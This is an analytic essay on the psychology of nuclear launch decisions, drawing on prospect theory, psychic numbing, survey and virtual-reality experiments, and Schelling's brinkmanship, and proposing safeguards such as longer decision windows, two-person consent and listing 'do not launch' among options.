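Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and they feel losses more strongly than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. They also tend to take risks to avoid a sure loss. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average.

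A leader's reference point therefore affects how much risk he will take. If he thinks his submarines are safe, a war would put everything he has at risk. But if he believes a rival's AI will expose them within a year, even if the AI does not work, he may see waiting as a certain loss and war as a gamble that might avoid it. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) quote General Hideki Tojo, who told Prince Fumimaro Konoe in 1941 that a man sometimes has to jump from a temple's high veranda with his eyes closed. They note that Japan's leaders knew attacking Pearl Harbor was a tremendous risk but thought it was their best chance of survival.

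In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) examined how losses affect support for using nuclear weapons. They gave 2,957 American adults a story in which Iran attacks the United States, leading to a ground war that the United States expects to win. Respondents could continue the war or drop a nuclear bomb to end it sooner. In most versions, between 100 and 40,000 Americans would die if the war continued, and the bomb would save them all. The bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in some versions and 2 million in others.

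Support for the smaller strike was 13.8% when the story mentioned political opposition to the war but no troop deaths, and 50% when 40,000 troops were at risk. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8% to 35.9% between the same two conditions. Even with 100 troops at risk, more than 20% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike. In that case, preferring the larger strike meant accepting the deaths of 20,000 civilians for each American soldier saved.

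Anyone weighing costs and benefits would find the bomb more attractive when it saved more soldiers, so rising support doesn't prove that people were reasoning badly. A more direct test of prospect theory is whether people value saving 8,000 troops more when it cuts deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it cuts them from 20,000 to 12,000, as the theory predicts. Slovic and colleagues found this pattern. However, respondents may also have considered the bomb ineffective if 12,000 Americans would still die.

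### Numbness to large numbers

Psychic numbing is the weakening of people's emotional response as the number of victims grows. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, Slovic and Lin quote the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could discuss the destruction of cities impersonally, because he could not "multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million".

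The Iran study gives some idea of the size of this effect. Each group of respondents considered only one strike. The larger strike would kill 20 times as many civilians as the smaller one, but 27.6% supported it, compared with 31.6% for the smaller. Support for the two differed little until at least 8,000 American troops were at risk. Beyond that point, some respondents began to compare the two death tolls. One said that killing 100,000 foreigners to save 40,000 Americans was acceptable, but killing 2 million was not.

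A leader briefed on three options, with death tolls of 5, 20 and 45 million, might feel much the same about all of them and so choose for some other reason, perhaps the number of military targets destroyed.

### Security and other values

When people have to trade one value against another, they often choose the option that does best on the value that is easiest to defend. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. In a 2023 presentation, Slovic argued that national security is the most defensible value for governments today. Officials may sincerely care about foreign civilians, but this concern tends to weaken or even collapse when it conflicts with security.

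This differs from numbing, because an official could be fully aware of the suffering and still leave it out of the decision. An adviser who recommends waiting may have to explain to an inquiry why he left the country exposed, while few officials expect to answer for deaths abroad. Prominence could also lead an official to approve an automated warning link because it is expected to save 30 seconds, without weighing how much it raises the risk of an accident.

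### Revenge

Once an enemy has destroyed a country's cities, retaliation can't bring them back, and it may not protect anyone if the enemy has already fired everything it had. A purely calculating leader might see no reason to retaliate, and an enemy who knew this might be less afraid to attack. Pauly and McDermott argue that the wish for revenge solves this problem, because almost everyone expects a victim to want to strike back. They think this wish contributes far more to nuclear deterrence than most theorists recognise.

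The same wish becomes dangerous when the supposed attack was an accident or never happened. In 1898, after an explosion sank the American battleship Maine in Havana harbour, Congress was so angry that it chose war with Spain. President William McKinley later said that a peaceful settlement might have been possible if public opinion had been calmer.

Slovic and colleagues measured a related trait, punitiveness, by asking respondents about eight attitudes, including support for the death penalty, belief in hell and the view that some people deserve to suffer. Those who endorsed five or more were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who endorsed one or none. With only 100 American lives at stake, more than 40% of the most punitive group chose a nuclear strike.

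Punitiveness explained most of the difference between the parties. Overall, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats supported the smaller strike, but among the most punitive respondents, the figures were 46.9% and 46.7%. Some of the eight questions, such as those on guns, abortion and Confederate monuments, measure political views as well as punitiveness, so the study can't fully separate the two. An American president's views on punishment would still be of some use to a rival trying to predict the president's reaction.

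Women supported nuclear strikes more than men did whenever the story gave a number of troop deaths, and less than men did when it gave none. Slovic and colleagues conclude that many of the women wanted to protect the troops, so revenge was not the only motive.

### Fifteen minutes in virtual reality

None of those respondents had to decide quickly, and none believed that missiles were on their way. The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the arms control researcher Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation that comes closer to a president's situation. They called it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that carries the president's launch codes. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Kütt works, describes the scenario. Warning systems report nuclear missiles heading for the United States, and the participant has 15 minutes to choose among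 retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation in late 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Most participants launched, and in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reposted newspaper story, Kütt says that "only very few decided not to respond" and that most people chose to escalate. Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway.

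In an announcement from the Princeton programme, Weiner and Kütt conclude that their results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as American policy assumes. The number of launches alone can't establish this, because a participant who believed the warning could have reasoned carefully that failing to retaliate would invite further attacks. It would be more revealing to know whether participants asked how reliable the warning was, or what would happen if they waited. Other researchers can check the transcripts of the participants' actions and interviews, which Weiner and Kütt (2025) have deposited in a public archive as *Nuclear Biscuit*.

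The simulation may also have encouraged people to launch, because all three options it offered were attacks. Participants could refuse them, but had to think of that themselves.

### How the list of options changes the choice

Weiner later tested this possibility in a survey experiment. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people chose not to launch when the list included that option. Some of them would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that these people wanted a fourth option but didn't have the presence of mind to ask for it. The article gives no percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

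In the Iran study, Slovic and colleagues first asked respondents to choose between the ground war and one nuclear strike, then offered them all three options together.

| | People first offered the smaller strike | People first offered the larger strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the strike when it was the only one offered | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Chose the smaller strike from the full list | 28.2% | 34.9% |
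| Chose the larger strike from the full list | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Chose either strike from the full list | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Among respondents who saw the larger strike first, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. Of these, 169 rejected the bomb that would kill 2 million and then accepted the one that would kill 100,000, which one respondent called "kind of like a bargain".

The Scientific American article explains this as the decoy effect, in which sellers add an unattractive product to make another look better. Slovic and colleagues' published analysis is more careful. Adding the larger strike for people who had seen only the smaller one, which is the proper test of a decoy, raised total support by less than one percentage point. The 169 people who changed their minds were not necessarily inconsistent, because someone can reasonably think that 2 million deaths are too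 many to save 20,000 soldiers and that 100,000 are not.

The last row of the table is stronger evidence of unstable preferences. By then everyone had the same three options, but 40.0% of one group and 32.2% of the other chose a nuclear strike. With more than 1,200 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People who had started with the larger strike apparently found the smaller one more acceptable by comparison. An adviser who described an enormous attack first could therefore make a limited one easier to approve, perhaps without meaning to.

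The comparison had the opposite effect on 59 respondents, who had supported a strike but switched to the ground war when they saw the two death tolls side by side. One wrote that soldiers know what they signed up for, but civilians had no choice.

Throughout this study, respondents considered first use against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, in a war they expected to win. The study is therefore better evidence of how people compare terrible options than of how they would respond to an attack warning.

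### The threat that leaves something to chance

The leader's unpredictability endangers everyone, but it may also give him bargaining power. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a nuclear-armed state can gain from threatening to raise the risk of war, without threatening to start one deliberately, even though the war would destroy it too. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and using such threats in a crisis is known as brinkmanship.

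Schelling imagined two climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to push the other over, since both would fall. But one can step closer to the edge, where the ground might give way, and the other may concede to make him stop.

Suppose a state would gain 20 from winning a dispute and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It should accept a risk of war of up to about 2%. A rival that would gain 50 and lose the same amount in a war should accept nearly 5%. Once the risk reaches 3%, the first state should back down. In practice, neither knows the exact risk or how much the other will accept, so each may go further than it intended.

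Schelling's theory doesn't fully explain where the chance of nuclear war comes from. Accidents happen in crises, but someone usually still has to decide how to respond. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither event started a war, because Kennedy and Khrushchev could still choose how to respond. If leaders always chose rationally, no accident would lead them to start a nuclear war, and the threat would lose its force.

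Pauly and McDermott answer that leaders do not always choose rationally. A leader who has full authority over his weapons may still lose control of himself. He might panic, launch in rage after a humiliation, or misread the enemy and so act on a false alarm. His rival can't know in advance whether he will. In the example above, if the rival's behaviour convinces the first state that there is a 3% chance of this happening, that state should back down, even though a human still makes the decision to launch.

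They say chance also comes from accidents and from the leader's lack of control over other people, such as a commander with advance authority to launch. But they think Schelling neglected human psychology, and that two biases make it more dangerous. Leaders overestimate their own control over events, so they may take risks they think they can manage. They also see the rival as more united and disciplined than it is, so they may take a pilot's mistake for a deliberate order. Leaders could misread an intrusion by a malfunctioning AI agent in the same way.

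Loss of self-control is hard to use as a tactic. President Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was so obsessed with communism that he might do anything. In October 1969 he sent 18 bombers armed with nuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. A North Vietnamese official later recalled that his government saw through the act, partly because Nixon was withdrawing troops at the time. Leaders who really seem irrational have another problem, because a rival has little reason to give in if they might attack whatever it does.

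The argument explains how a threat can be believable when carrying it out would make no sense. Research on emotion and some suggestive episodes support it. In 1973, for example, the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger that leaders in Moscow were so angry that they wanted to send troops to the Middle East. But the ambassador may have said this as a bargaining tactic. No leader has ever started a nuclear war in a rage, so historians have no cases where self-control failed completely to compare with the crises where it held.

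A leader who relies on AI may be more exposed to these risks than he realises. He might think that a program that calculates the odds of escalation has made the crisis manageable, and so move closer to war, even though the program can't calculate how angry his rival will be after the next humiliation.

### Whether leaders choose as the public does

Most of these experiments tested members of the public or students, while only a handful of people can order a nuclear strike. Leaders have more information and experience, and they would face the consequences of their decision. They also reached office through a process that may favour people who take risks or stay calm.

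Kertzer's comparison of elites and ordinary citizens is the broadest test of whether this matters. It found that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two groups. The comparison used 162 pairs of results, each measuring how the same change in a question affected both groups. Kertzer also examined decades of foreign policy opinion surveys and found that many differences in attitude between the groups came from differences in traits such as age, sex and education rather than expertise.

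His result is about the effects of changing a question. Leaders could be far less willing than the public to use nuclear weapons but react just as strongly to an extra option on the list. For example, support might rise from 28% to 40% among the public and from 3% to 15% among leaders. The menu experiments are therefore more relevant to leaders than the overall levels of support, which are a poor guide to what a president would do.

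Kertzer's comparisons of elites and the public covered many political subjects, and few resembled a nuclear alert. An average across them can't rule out a large gap between the two groups on one question. In Schwartz and Horowitz's study of automated threats, for instance, members of the British public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but MPs did not.

Public opinion may also affect leaders directly. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) summarises a survey experiment by Smetana, Vranka and others on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support made these policymakers significantly more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons. It also changed their views on whether national leaders would order a strike.

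A president with ten minutes to decide has no time to poll the public, and any idea he has of what it would want may be wrong. The surveys are therefore useful even if leaders think differently from voters.

The best available evidence on people in similar jobs comes from surveys and wargames with officials and officers, and it gives no reason to think that experience removes these biases. No one knows whether people who become leaders of nuclear states are unusually good at resisting these biases, and there are too few such leaders to test this in an experiment.

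### Longer decision windows

More time helps when it allows new evidence to arrive. Suppose the leader who thinks there is an 84% chance of attack after a satellite alert will get a report from ground radars in five minutes. The radars detect 95% of attacks and give false alarms 1% of the time. If they detect nothing, his estimate falls to 21%. If they detect an attack, it rises to more than 99%. If he decides before they report, he gives up information that could change his mind.

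Time can also let people think of other options. When Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, he favoured an air strike against them. After almost a week of secret discussion, he chose a naval blockade instead. He had that time because the Soviet Union did not yet know he had found the missiles.

Governments can give leaders more time to decide by making submarines and the command network more likely to survive an attack, which makes waiting less dangerous. This is slow and expensive, but it removes much of the pressure to decide quickly. Rivals could also agree to keep missiles with short flight times away from each other's capitals. Faster software might save a few minutes of analysis, though commanders may respond by expecting a faster decision.

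Extra time won't necessarily calm anyone. Anger may fade during an hour of waiting, or it may grow as reports of casualties arrive. The extra time is most useful if the staff know beforehand what evidence they will seek and when they expect to receive it.

### A second person's consent

Slovic and colleagues argue that authority to order nuclear use should not rest with one person. Since the experiments described earlier found groups as biased as individuals, adding a second person to the discussion might achieve little. But a veto would let either person stop the order. If a president would wrongly order a launch in one of every ten false alarms, and a second official would make the same mistake equally often and independently, both would approve a launch in only one of every 100 false alarms.

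The president and the second official would not be fully independent, since they would hear the same briefing and the official might owe his job to the president. If the official approved half of the president's mistaken orders, the risk of one going through would fall from one in 10 to one in 20. Separate briefings and an official whom the president could not dismiss during the crisis would lower it further.

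The main objection is that a veto could also block a justified order, and a rival who expected this might be less afraid to attack. The second official might also be dead or out of reach. These problems are serious for retaliation after nuclear weapons have exploded, but much less so for first use, when the country is not yet under nuclear attack and usually has time to find another official. A sensible rule would require a second official's consent for first use and leave the procedure for confirmed retaliation as it is. Launch on warning is harder to resolve because a second person would be most useful there but least likely to be available in time.

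### Putting waiting on the list

Adding the option to wait is the easiest of these changes, because it would require no treaty or new equipment and would leave the president's existing options in place. Weiner wants advisers to present the choice not to launch as prominently as the nuclear options. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes, in the same format, along with non-nuclear responses and signals of de-escalation.

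The description of waiting should say that the president might lose most of the land-based missiles in a large attack, and how many warheads on submarines would remain. If the page says only "wait", it may look like doing nothing. The order of the options also matters, given what happened when people saw the larger strike first. Officials should settle the order in peacetime, so that no adviser can use it to steer the president during a crisis.

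Post, Slovic and McDermott also want briefings to make the human consequences vivid, to counteract numbing. They observe that killing one person in the room to obtain the launch codes would feel worse than ordering the deaths of millions. But vivid descriptions of American deaths could strengthen the wish for revenge. In the Iran study, merely giving a number for American deaths increased support for using the bomb. A briefing should therefore describe the victims on both sides, including those the president's order would kill.

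All of this assumes that waiting will bring evidence the leader can trust. If he thinks a rival's AI can hide half of its attacks from the ground radars, then when the radars detect nothing, his estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 84% to only about 72%, instead of to 21%. He then has much less reason to use the time he has gained. Warning systems therefore need sensors that work in different ways and do not share software, so that a rival who defeats one sensor does not automatically defeat the others.
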